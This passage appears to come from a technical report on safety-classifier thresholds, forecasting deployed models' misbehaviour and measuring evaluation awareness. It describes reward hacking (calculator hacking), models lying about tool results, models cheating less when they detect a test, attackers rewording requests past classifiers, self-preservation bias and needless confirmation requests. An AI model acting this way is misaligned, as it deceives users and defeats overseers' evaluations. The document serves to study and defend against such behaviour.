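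Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises. If four equally large score bands, from lowest to highest, contain 1%, 4%, 3% and 10% harmful cases, it averages the two that are out of order and returns 1%, 3.5%, 3.5% and 10%. This can fit odd shapes that Platt scaling can't, but it needs more data because each step is estimated only from its own cases. It can also be dangerous at low scores, because if the sample happens to contain no harmful cases below some score, it gives everything there a probability of zero.

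All three corrections depend on the base rate in the labelled cases. Suppose a classifier is well calibrated on a test set that is half harmful, and it gives a request a score of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. In traffic where 1 request in 100 is harmful, the odds shrink by a factor of 99, and the probability that the request is harmful is about 8%. Where 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, that probability is about 0.009%. This adjustment works only if harmful and harmless requests each look the same in live traffic as in the test set.

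### Setting the threshold by cost

Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, C_miss the cost of passing a harmful request and C_alarm the cost of blocking a harmless one. Passing the request has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_alarm. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

p > C_alarm / (C_alarm + C_miss)

The threshold is 0.5 if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, 0.2 if a miss is four times as bad, and 1/10,001, or about 0.0001, if a miss is 10,000 times as bad. On traffic with 1 harmful request in 100,000, even the request that scored 90% on the balanced test has a probability of being harmful just below this last threshold, so the formula would let it through.

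A developer who distrusts precise estimates of how bad each error is can still use the formula to work out the ratio that a threshold implies. For example, blocking at a calibrated probability of 1% treats a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The developer can then judge whether that ratio is right for the harm in question. A single ratio won't suit every harm, so a developer may need several thresholds.

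Calibration is hardest to check at the low thresholds that severe harms require. Suppose a tester wants to confirm that requests scored 0.0001 are harmful once in 10,000 times. To see about 30 harmful cases, the tester would have to label about 300,000 requests with that score. Even then, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.00007 to 0.00014. If the tester labeled only 10,000 requests and the true rate were three times the score, there would still be a 5% chance of finding no harmful cases.

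Ding and colleagues report that their annotators labelled about 25 items an hour from scratch and about 90 with a language model's suggestions. At those speeds, 300,000 labels would take 12,000 hours from scratch or 3,300 with suggestions, with one annotator per item. Labelling mistakes are a worse problem. If annotators wrongly marked one in a thousand harmless requests as harmful, they would add about 300 false cases to the 30 real ones.

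Platt scaling will still estimate a probability for this band, but it does so by extending a curve fitted mostly to higher scores. A developer who can't afford the labels shouldn't treat 0.0001 as a measured probability.

### Capping the miss rate

A developer can choose a threshold without estimating probabilities or how bad each kind of error is. The developer decides what miss rate is tolerable, then takes the highest score threshold that stays within it, which gives the fewest false alarms. This is the Neyman–Pearson approach. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that, for a given limit on misses, the rule with the fewest false alarms flags a case when the evidence is sufficiently more likely to appear in a harmful case than in a harmless one.

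The threshold comes from harmful cases alone. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested five classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and set the threshold at the fifth percentile of the scores for 100 harmful requests, aiming to miss about 5%. On 320 more harmful requests from the same collection, the classifiers missed between 2.2% and 5.6%.

A cap on misses places no limit on the number of false alarms. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier has a miss rate of 5% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%:

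- Catches: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- Misses: 100 × 0.05 = 5
- False alarms: 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

More than 99% of the flags are wrong, even though both error rates are low. Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. If the service only withholds the answer, one harmless request in a thousand goes unanswered. If it bans the account, it bans about 105 innocent users for every guilty one. With a miss 10,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, the 95 catches justify up to 950,000 false alarms, and the developer should probably lower the threshold further.

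Checking the flagged requests with a second classifier can remove many of the false alarms, and OpenAI does this by following a fast classifier with a slower one. If the second classifier also missed 5%, wrongly flagged 1% and made its errors independently of the first, about 90 catches and 100 false alarms would remain. The real improvement would be smaller because the same cases are usually difficult for both classifiers.

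### A threshold with a guarantee

Suppose the cap is a miss rate of 2% and a tester has 500 harmful cases. Missing exactly 10 of them is weak evidence that the classifier's true miss rate is 2% or lower, because a classifier with a higher true rate could easily miss that few by chance. A rule that accepts any threshold with 10 or fewer misses is therefore too lenient.

A stricter test is to calculate how likely the result would be if the threshold were unacceptable. If the true miss rate were 2%, the classifier would miss 10 of the 500 cases on average. The probability of 4 or fewer misses would be 2.8%, and the probability of 5 or fewer would be 6.5%. At 95% confidence, the tester can therefore accept at most 4 misses. (With no misses, 150 cases would be enough by the 3/n rule.) 95% confidence means that this procedure would approve an unacceptable threshold in at most 5% of repeated tests.

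This calculation assumes that the tester fixed the threshold beforehand. If the tester tries many rules, one may pass by luck, just as one of many classifier versions may. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% chance of a false pass equally among the rules. With ten rules, each gets 0.5%, and the tester can accept only 2 misses in 500. With a hundred, the limit is 1 miss. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) tested 315 rules for deciding when to trust an image classifier and applied this correction. With 250 labelled images, two of the five scoring methods had no threshold that could be certified at a 5% error rate. Correcting for 315 rules would require a safety classifier to catch all 500 harmful cases.

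*Learn then Test* (2021) describes a general method that can avoid most of this penalty. The tester lists the thresholds in advance, usually from strictest to loosest, tests each one at the full 5% and stops at the first failure. The tester can approve an unacceptable threshold only if the first unacceptable one on the list passes, and the chance of that is at most 5% however long the list is. For a miss rate, misses can only increase as the threshold rises, so the tester simply raises it to the fifth-lowest score among the 500 harmful cases, which leaves four below it. A tester who also compares different classifiers or prompts still needs to correct for those comparisons.

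Messoudi and Mansar compared three ways of choosing a threshold, using eight classifiers and a document-ranking model on six datasets, four on safety and two on document search. For each dataset, they set several limits on the share of harmful cases (or relevant documents) among the items the system did not flag.

| Rule | Thresholds that could be checked | Exceeded the limit on test data | Average excess |
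|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the score as a probability | 250 | 42.0% | 7.1 points |
| Stay within the limit on the labelled sample | 209 | 51.7% | 1.2 points |
| Learn then Test, 90% confidence | 153 | 7.8% | 0.1 points |

Choosing a threshold that just meets the limit on the sample failed about half the time, as expected, because it leaves no margin for error. But it usually missed the limit by a little, whereas trusting the scores sometimes missed it by a lot, in one case by 73 points. Learn then Test was reliable but often found no acceptable threshold. With a limit of 5%, it found one in only 10 of 47 combinations of model and dataset. When it finds none, the system has to block everything, or the developer has to find more data or a better classifier.

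This study limited the harmful share of passed cases, not the miss rate (the share of harmful cases that pass). Between 44% and 67% of the cases in its safety datasets were harmful. On traffic with 1 harmful request in 100,000, a classifier that passed everything would easily meet a 5% limit on the harmful share of passed cases. For rare harms, the developer should therefore apply the test to the miss rate.

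*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) gives a different guarantee. For misses, its rule is to choose the loosest threshold at which

(misses + 1) / (harmful cases + 1) ≤ cap

With 500 harmful cases and a cap of 2%, this rule allows 9 misses. It guarantees a miss rate of at most 2% on average over all the samples the tester might have drawn, but any particular threshold may have a higher miss rate. The next table shows how much this matters if the tester raises the threshold as far as each rule allows.

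| Rule | Misses allowed in 500 | Chance that the true miss rate exceeds 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rate within the cap | 10 | 58% |
| Conformal risk control | 9 | 46% |
| Learn then Test, 95% confidence | 4 | 3% |

A guarantee that holds on average makes sense for a developer who refits thresholds every week across dozens of products, because results above and below the cap roughly cancel out. Learn then Test is the better choice for a single release decision, where a 46% chance of exceeding the cap is hard to defend.

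Standard conformal risk control also requires that the loss never increase as the threshold becomes stricter. Misses meet this condition, but the harmful share of passed cases may not, because a stricter threshold can remove more harmless cases than harmful ones. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) explains that the original proof uses the condition to show that one additional case can't change the chosen threshold in a way that breaks the guarantee. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes a repair in which the tester replaces the loss at each threshold with the worst loss at that threshold or any stricter one. This restores the guarantee but tends to make the threshold more cautious.

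Neither method requires a good classifier. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) stresses that such guarantees hold regardless of how well the underlying model fits. But if the classifier ranks cases badly, the tester gets a valid threshold that blocks nearly everyone.

### Moving a threshold to a new policy, new data or a new classifier

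A threshold suits only one policy, so a stricter or looser policy needs a different one. To test whether changing the threshold is enough, Ding and colleagues labelled 4,000 items by severity and scored several classifiers under strict, moderate and loose policies. They measured F1, which combines the share of harmful items that a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. On prompts, Qwen3Guard fell from 83.0 under the strict policy to 67.1 under the loose one, even though the researchers had refitted its threshold for each. This is probably because a guard trained to separate safe from unsafe gives moderate and extreme violations similar scores, so no threshold can allow the moderate ones and block the extreme ones. Llama Guard 3 scored 66.7 under the strict policy, the same as a classifier that flags everything would score, since half of the items were benign.

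FlexGuard, which scores severity, was steadier. On prompts, it scored 80.6, 83.6 and 76.6 with the preset thresholds of 20, 40 and 60, and 84.0, 83.1 and 78.3 with thresholds fitted to 400 labelled prompts. Refitting helped most on model responses under the loose policy, where the score rose from 77.0 to 82.4. Ding and colleagues call FlexGuard's risk scores "calibrated", meaning that they follow the severity labels. A risk score of 40 isn't a 40% chance of harm, so the cost formula doesn't apply to it. Fitting a threshold to maximize F1 also doesn't guarantee a particular miss rate.

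A classifier's error rates can change on new data even when the policy and the classifier stay the same. Messoudi and Mansar tested Jev, a commercial model whose maker describes its scores as calibrated probabilities. At a threshold of 0.15, 3.3% of the prompts it passed were harmful on one moderation dataset and 20.8% on another. The second dataset contained more harmful prompts, but that alone would have raised the share only to about 8%, and the classifier also made more errors on the new material. Wu and colleagues had a better result at Xiaohongshu. They applied a threshold unchanged to a second, differently balanced set of accounts, and 95.7% of the accounts it flagged were risky. Both sets came from the same platform, which probably helped.

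Replacing the classifier is riskier still. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (Talukder and Haque, 2026) compared six models on the same 28,058 moments in which a conversational assistant might offer a hint. Like safety classifiers, these models decide whether to act or stay silent. Keeping false alarms at 2% required a threshold of 0.205 for one model and 0.725 for another. In the worst case, running a model at another's threshold lowered its F1 score by 28 points. The model that ranked the moments best was also the worst calibrated, so its ranking performance didn't indicate where to set its threshold. A developer who upgrades a safety classifier should therefore refit the threshold, even if the new version ranks cases better.

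### Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

A threshold can keep the same miss rate on new data and still become unusable. Schwarz's study shows this for activation probes, which are small classifiers of a model's internal activity and resemble some of GPT-6 Astra's safeguards.

Schwarz built a probe for each of five open models, including versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen 2.5. He recorded each model's activity on 100 plainly harmful requests and 100 ordinary ones, then scored new requests by how far the activity they produced lay in the direction from the harmless average to the harmful average. On a broad test, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, with AUROCs of at least 0.996. They wrongly blocked at most 1.2% of 250 harmless but dangerous-looking requests from XSTest.

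He then tried the probes on 70 matched pairs of requests. The two requests in each pair had the same topic and similar wording, but one asked for harmful help and the other for help with legitimate work. For example, one might ask for help deploying a piece of malware and the other for help analysing it after an attack. At the original thresholds, the probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless ones (the Llama probe blocked 69 of the 70).

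The probes scored the harmful request higher than its harmless partner in 83% to 93% of the pairs. But a harmless request about malware often scored higher than a harmful request about something else, so no single threshold could separate the two groups. When Schwarz refitted the thresholds on some of the pairs and tested them on the rest, the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate was still 23% to 33%. Three of the five probes met all the criteria he had set in advance for calling this an "entanglement wall", and the evidence on the other two was mixed.

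More flexible probes trained on the same broad data made the opposite error. They blocked at most 21% of the harmless requests in the pairs but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. Training on matched pairs cut the average error to between 4% and 11% for the three models tested this way. The models' internal activity therefore contained the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, but the probes hadn't learned to use it from the broad training data.

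These results come from 70 pairs, written by language models and reviewed by one researcher, though three further sets of pairs showed a similar loss of ranking. The models studied are also much older than those in current products. Even so, the study gives developers good reason to include matched pairs when they fit a probe and its threshold. Better training can't solve the whole problem, because some differences aren't in the request, such as whether the person asking about malware is authorised to work on the affected system.

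### What each method assumes, and how attackers break it

The cost formula assumes that scores near the threshold are true probabilities on the traffic the classifier will receive. A cap on the miss rate assumes that the harmful cases used to set the threshold resemble those that will arrive later. Learn then Test requires the labelled and future cases to be independent draws from the same population, and the tester must fix the classifier and the order of the thresholds before looking at the labels. Conformal risk control needs a slightly weaker condition, that the labelled cases and the new one are equally likely to appear in any order.

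An attacker who chooses requests according to how the classifier responds violates all of these assumptions. Suppose a threshold has a true miss rate of 2% on harmful requests like those in the test. If each rewording of a request has an independent 2% chance of getting through, an attacker who keeps rewording it has an even chance of succeeding within 35 attempts. The attacker can then reuse the successful wording or publish it, and the miss rate on that wording is 100%. The 2% guarantee still holds for the population the test sampled, but the attacker's requests no longer come from that population.

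A larger test set doesn't help with this, since it only measures the original population more precisely. Lowering the threshold to create a safety margin may force the attacker to make more attempts, but we can't calculate how many from the old cases. Messoudi and Mansar don't claim that their guarantees hold under such attacks, and they recommend recalibrating periodically or adapting the method to the shift. A developer who refits the threshold after an attack gets a new guarantee, but it covers only requests like those already collected.

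## Predicting behaviour after release from scores before release

A released model soon encounters cases unlike those in its tests. Users ask for things no tester thought of, keep conversations and agent runs going for longer than most tests do, and send far more requests than a developer can try beforehand. Some models also behave differently in a test because they detect that they are being tested. A developer can therefore only forecast how often a candidate model will misbehave in use, and can't check the forecast until after release.

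### What a clean test leaves open at scale

Suppose a candidate model gives no harmful answer in 30,000 test conversations that match the mix of live traffic. By the 3/n rule, its true rate of harmful conversations could still be as high as 1 in 10,000. If the product handles 10 million conversations a day, anywhere from zero to 1,000 of them could be harmful. To lower that upper limit to one a day, the developer would need 30 million test conversations with no harmful answer, as many as the product handles in three days.

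Longer conversations raise the limit further. If the test conversations had one answer each and live ones average seven, the same clean result is consistent with up to about 7,000 conversations a day that contain a harmful answer, even if the risk per answer stays constant throughout a conversation.

### Replaying past conversations

Developers can make test requests realistic by reusing live ones. OpenAI published a method for this, Deployment Simulation, in June 2026 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues). The researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with an older model and remove identifying details. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the candidate model write the next reply. GPT-5 Thinking then judges the reply, using a separate prompt for each kind of misbehaviour.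 The share of replies it flags is the forecast. After release, the researchers use the same judge to score a sample of the model's real replies and measure the forecast's error.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4. The judge looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were mostly forbidden content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a tool. The study excluded business customers, API traffic, the coding product Codex, conversations with attachments and users who don't let OpenAI train on their data.

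The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective, so GPT-5.4 was the real test. The team registered its forecasts before that model's release, then replaced them in April 2026 after improving the simulation. The model was already in use by then, but the team had not yet looked at the results.

Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with those from two simpler methods. The first used the previous model's rate for each kind of misbehaviour as the forecast. The second used Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave, which OpenAI already uses in its safety reports. For each category, the team worked out how failure rates on these prompts related to rates in live use for three earlier models, then applied the same relation to GPT-5.4. They could do this for only nine categories, all of them types of forbidden content.

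### How close the forecasts came

The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If the true rate were 10 per 100,000 replies, a forecast off by that factor would be 15 or about 6.7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. The table gives rates for seven of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

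| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

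The simulation did best where behaviour changed most. Across three releases, the rate of some forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts did so in seven. For GPT-5.4, 11 of the 20 categories changed that much. In eight of those, the simulation's forecast was closer to the actual rate than the previous model's rate was. The simulation was also more accurate than Challenging Prompts in all four categories where the two could be compared.

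Over all 20 categories, the simulation beat the previous rate in only 11. On the score the team had chosen in advance, which penalises forecasts that gave the observed count a low probability, the simulation did slightly worse on average than assuming no change. It beat the Challenging Prompts baseline in six of nine categories. The average difference was just significant (p = 0.047), but the team had corrected an error in that baseline after seeing the results and doesn't treat the finding as confirmed.

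The better result for large changes is hard to use before release, because nobody yet knows which rates will change. The baseline is also weak there, since assuming no change is wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in each of those categories. A developer can reasonably take a large forecast rise as a warning, as with lying about tools, but a forecast of little or no misbehaviour is less trustworthy. Of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, 12 were too low and seven too high, and all five that were off by more than a factor of two were too low. If the limit for release had been 20 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, GPT-5.4 would have passed easily on the forecast and then exceeded the limit in use.

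### Calculator hacking and the largest source of error

Calculator hacking is when a model uses its web browser to do a sum but behaves as though it had searched for information. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, which means learning to earn credit in training without doing what the developer wanted. Calculator hacking appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new kind of misalignment the researchers know of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. They found that an automated audit, which searches simulated GPT-5.1 replies for misbehaviour nobody has yet listed, would have revealed it before release.

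An audit of GPT-5.4's real replies found no new kinds of misbehaviour. The team calculates that the audit would have missed a new kind only if it occurred in fewer than about 1 in 35,000 replies. This assumes that the audit detects anything that occurs at least ten times in the sample, and the main evidence for that is that it detected calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

The simulation was much worse at predicting how common calculator hacking would be in GPT-5.4; its forecast was too low by a factor of 21. To find out why, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the model and conversations matched those in real use, any large difference in the rates had to come from the simulation itself, which turned out to be the main source of the largest errors. Using GPT-5.2's conversations instead of GPT-5.4's would by itself have caused an error of at most about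 2.5-fold.

Williams and colleagues suspect the problem arose because they generated the replies with different software from that used to serve ChatGPT. They have since fixed this, but the forecasts in the table predate the fix. They also found rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of this. They now think replaying only the most recent conversations would have worked better.

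### Simulating tools for agents

Agent runs are harder to replay. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one run, such as reading files or sending network requests, and the results depend on systems that have changed since the original run. A developer can't safely let an unreleased model act on live systems, because it might leak data or damage something during the test.

OpenAI has another language model write the tool's response. It tested this on about 120,000 Codex runs by its own employees. The simulating model had the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls with their results, and read-only access to network services. GPT-5.4 then compared a real continuation of each run with a simulated one and judged which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% when it had all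 of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Simulated GPT-5.4 runs also showed about as much misaligned behaviour as real ones. But a more capable model may notice signs of a simulation that GPT-5.4 missed. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that each generation is better at detecting tests, and that inconsistent tool results can reveal even a simulation built from real conversations.

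### Public conversations for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators don't have ChatGPT's private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests a public substitute called WildChat, a set of a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024. Users agreed to share these conversations in return for free access. The researchers replayed about 100,000 of them with five OpenAI models and compared the rates of misaligned behaviour with those in ChatGPT.

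The average forecast was off by a factor of about three, and 95% were within a factor of 11. A forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 replies could mean a true rate from about 1 to 110. In the main study's comparison on three models, the average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent ChatGPT conversations. WildChat still revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to the real rate, although its conversations took place long before that model existed.

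The predictions were poor for agentic misbehaviour, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task. Errors in those six categories were about 37 times larger than in the rest. This is unsurprising, since two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages. Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the judge, the average error for misalignment rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, although the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

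Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 as the judge of whether replies showed any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models had also been tested with Petri, an Anthropic tool that stages artificial conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour, and the two methods ranked them almost identically. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may mostly be detecting ordinary faults, such as invented facts. GPT-5.4 may also favour other OpenAI models. Replacing it with o3 barely changed the ranking, but this doesn't rule out the bias because o3 is also an OpenAI model.

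An outside evaluator can therefore use WildChat to compare chat models or to challenge a developer's claim that a common fault is rare. The evaluator can't use it to show that a fault's rate is below a strict limit, or to learn much about agents. Evaluators also depend on developers to tell them how accurate the method is, because only the developers know the real rates.

### Estimating behaviour too rare to see

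OpenAI doesn't expect Deployment Simulation to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. On a product with 10 million messages a day, behaviour slightly rarer than that would occur almost 50 times a day. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million, but would occur about once a day on a product with 10 million conversations a day.

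Testers can learn more from each prompt by sending it many times, because a language model's answers vary. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it was set to always produce its most likely next word, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when the researchers let its answers vary and sent each request 10,000 times.

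Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such probabilities to forecast what will happen with far more prompts. They call the chance that a given prompt produces the harmful behaviour its elicitation probability. Let Q(n) be the level that one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. For large n, they find that it roughly follows a power law:

−ln Q(n) = c × n^(−k)

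The constants c and k come from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test. Under this law, −ln Q(n) shrinks by the same proportion each time n grows tenfold. Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−4. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. At that rate, it will be about 2.67 at one prompt in 10,000 and 1.78 at one in 100,000, so the forecast is that the worst of 100,000 prompts will succeed about 1.7% of the time. If the tester had asked each of the first 1,000 prompts only once, the model would almost certainly have passed.

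The researchers tested this mainly on prompts that sought instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. To save computation, most of the tests measured the chance that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, although a real attacker would accept any wording that worked.

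The method assumes that future prompts come from the same population as the test prompts and that attackers don't adapt to the model's answers. It also assumes that the pattern among the ten worst test prompts continues among prompts much rarer than any in the test. Jones and colleagues checked this only up to a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts. A month of traffic at 10 million conversations a day is ten thousand times larger than a test of 30,000 conversations.

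Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed to estimate each probability by altering the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often. They then weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write an answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of an answer. This way, 500 samples can be enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, which outsiders don't have for most leading models.

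The same study found that rewording a request in harmless-looking ways can greatly affect the chance of a harmful answer. Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer to one request was 5 in a trillion, but for the worst of 25 rewordings it was 0.15%. A tester who uses only one wording of each request may therefore seriously underestimate the risk.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) present a method that needs only the model's answers, in some cases as few as 200. But they applied it to excessively long or repetitive answers, using artificial prompts, and they warn against treating the probabilities it estimates as rates in real use.

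### Measuring whether models recognise tests

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed a separate copy of the model a finished conversation and asked whether it was real or a test. They searched the model's reasoning for remarks that it was facing an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends. They also searched the reasoning for "metagaming", which is any reasoning about how someone might grade or oversee the model.

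| Measure | Real traffic | Simulated traffic | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Model mentions an alignment test in its reasoning | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests, 0% in capability tests |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

By all three measures, the simulated conversations were much more like real use than like conventional tests. The separate copy mostly recognised the tests by their format, such as exam-style questions.

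Remarks in a model's reasoning may reveal only some of its awareness of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open models and found that their internal activity distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness, and the correlation between the internal signal and what the model wrote never exceeded 0.19. The internal signal was fairly weak in some of the models, so these results don't prove that the models were silently aware of the tests, but they do suggest that counting remarks is a poor way to show that a model didn't notice. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic also acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

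A model can look safer than it is when it knows it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes giving two Anthropic models a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The newer model cheated more than half as often as the older one without the line, and about an eighth as often with it. A test that was obviously a test would therefore have greatly exaggerated the improvement. peralice calls the result tentative, and this comparison comes from a single task.

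A model can also behave worse in a test than in real use. Infobae describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that compared how six models respected warnings in a test and in real Codex situations that only roughly matched it. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They said they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they thought they were supposed to resist planted instructions, perhaps because they took the warning for a trick.

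Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, found a similar effect in Qwen3-32B, which complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated them as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it treated them as a test of its limits. Awareness sometimes makes no visible difference. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), suppressing the internal signs of awareness in two models did not increase self-preservation in either.

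A developer therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by adding a fixed amount to the measured rate of misbehaviour, because the size and even the direction of the effect depend on the model and on what it infers the tester wants. Comparing test results with similar cases from real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, gives a better estimate, but a new model has no such cases until people start using it.

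### What replayed conversations leave out

Old conversations contain only what people asked of the old model. If the new one can do more or comes with new tools, people will use it in new ways. This is a particular problem for a developer who wants to lift a restriction, because the restriction has affected what users asked. If a product has always refused to build exploits, many users who want one will have given up or gone elsewhere, and few saved conversations will show what they would have asked next. Deployment Simulation also generates only one reply per conversation, so it doesn't show how users would respond to the new model. Early attempts to simulate several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts, but those forecasts were for ordinary ChatGPT use.

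Determined attackers will look for weaknesses in the new model, while the saved conversations contain attacks on the old one. OpenAI says developers still need adversarial tests and red-teaming, in which people try to make the model misbehave.

Finally, the same judge makes the forecast and checks it after release. If it misses 90% of some harm, it may forecast 2 cases per 100,000 replies and later find 2, when the true rate is 20. The forecast would look perfect, and correcting for the judge's errors would help only if someone had measured the miss rate separately. Several of OpenAI's categories also depend on what the model writes in its reasoning. For example, the judge counts a false statement as a fabricated fact only if the reasoning indicates that the model knew it was false. If a future model stopped writing down such evidence, both the forecast and the measured rate would fall, even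 if the model deceived people just as often.

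## Deciding whether a low score should lift a restriction

A low score is evidence that a candidate model is safe, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often unsafe models also score low. The developer must then compare the remaining risk with the benefit of each degree of access. The same score may be enough to justify giving the model to selected users but not to the public.

### What a low score does to the estimate

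Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its candidate model is unsafe, meaning that it would cause some named harm more often than the developer can accept. The developer runs a test on which 95% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones get a low score. Out of 1,000 such candidates, 200 would be unsafe, and 60 of those would score low. Of the 800 safe ones, 760 would score low. So 60 of the 820 low-scoring models, or 7.3%, would be unsafe. Bayes' rule gives the same result:

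P(unsafe | low) = P(unsafe) × P(low | unsafe) / P(low) = 0.20 × 0.30 / (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 7.3%

Now suppose many unsafe models recognise the test and behave well during it, so that 80% of all unsafe models score low. Then 160 of the 920 low-scoring models are unsafe, or 17.4%. The developer would see the same low score as in the first case but learn almost nothing from it.

The chance that a low-scoring model is unsafe depends much more here on how often unsafe models score low than on how often safe ones do. Reducing the share of unsafe models that score low from 30% to 15% would lower that chance from 7.3% to 3.8%. If every safe model scored low instead, it would fall only to 7.0%.

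### Inputs that developers seldom know

The same arithmetic applies when a classifier passes a single request, but in that case a tester can measure the miss rate by collecting hundreds of harmful requests. Nobody has hundreds of unsafe models of the same kind as the candidate, so a miss rate like the 30% in the example is usually a guess.

*Calibrating alignment evals*, an online essay, argues that a 97% pass rate means little unless we know the test's sensitivity, which is the share of real faults it detects. In the essay's example, a model that scores low on a test that catches 60% of unsafe models still has a 9.5% chance of being unsafe. If the test catches 99%, the chance is about 0.3%. The essay proposes measuring sensitivity by training copies of a model to have known faults, such as flattering users or misbehaving when a trigger appears, and counting how many the test catches. The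 developer can also vary the strength of each fault to find the weakest one the test detects.

Planted faults may be easier to catch than faults that arise by themselves. Training many copies of a leading model is also expensive, and testing only a few proves little. If the test caught ten out of ten unsafe copies, up to 26% of such models could still score low, at 95% confidence. At that 26% rate, the candidate would still have a 6.4% chance of being unsafe, hardly better than the 7.3% based on a guess.

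The 20% starting estimate is also hard to defend. A developer can check how many of its earlier models proved unsafe after similar tests, but it has few earlier models, and each new one differs from the last. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), a study of self-driving cars, describes a cautious method. The assessor states only the parts of the starting belief that the evidence supports, then calculates the result using the least favourable belief consistent with those parts.

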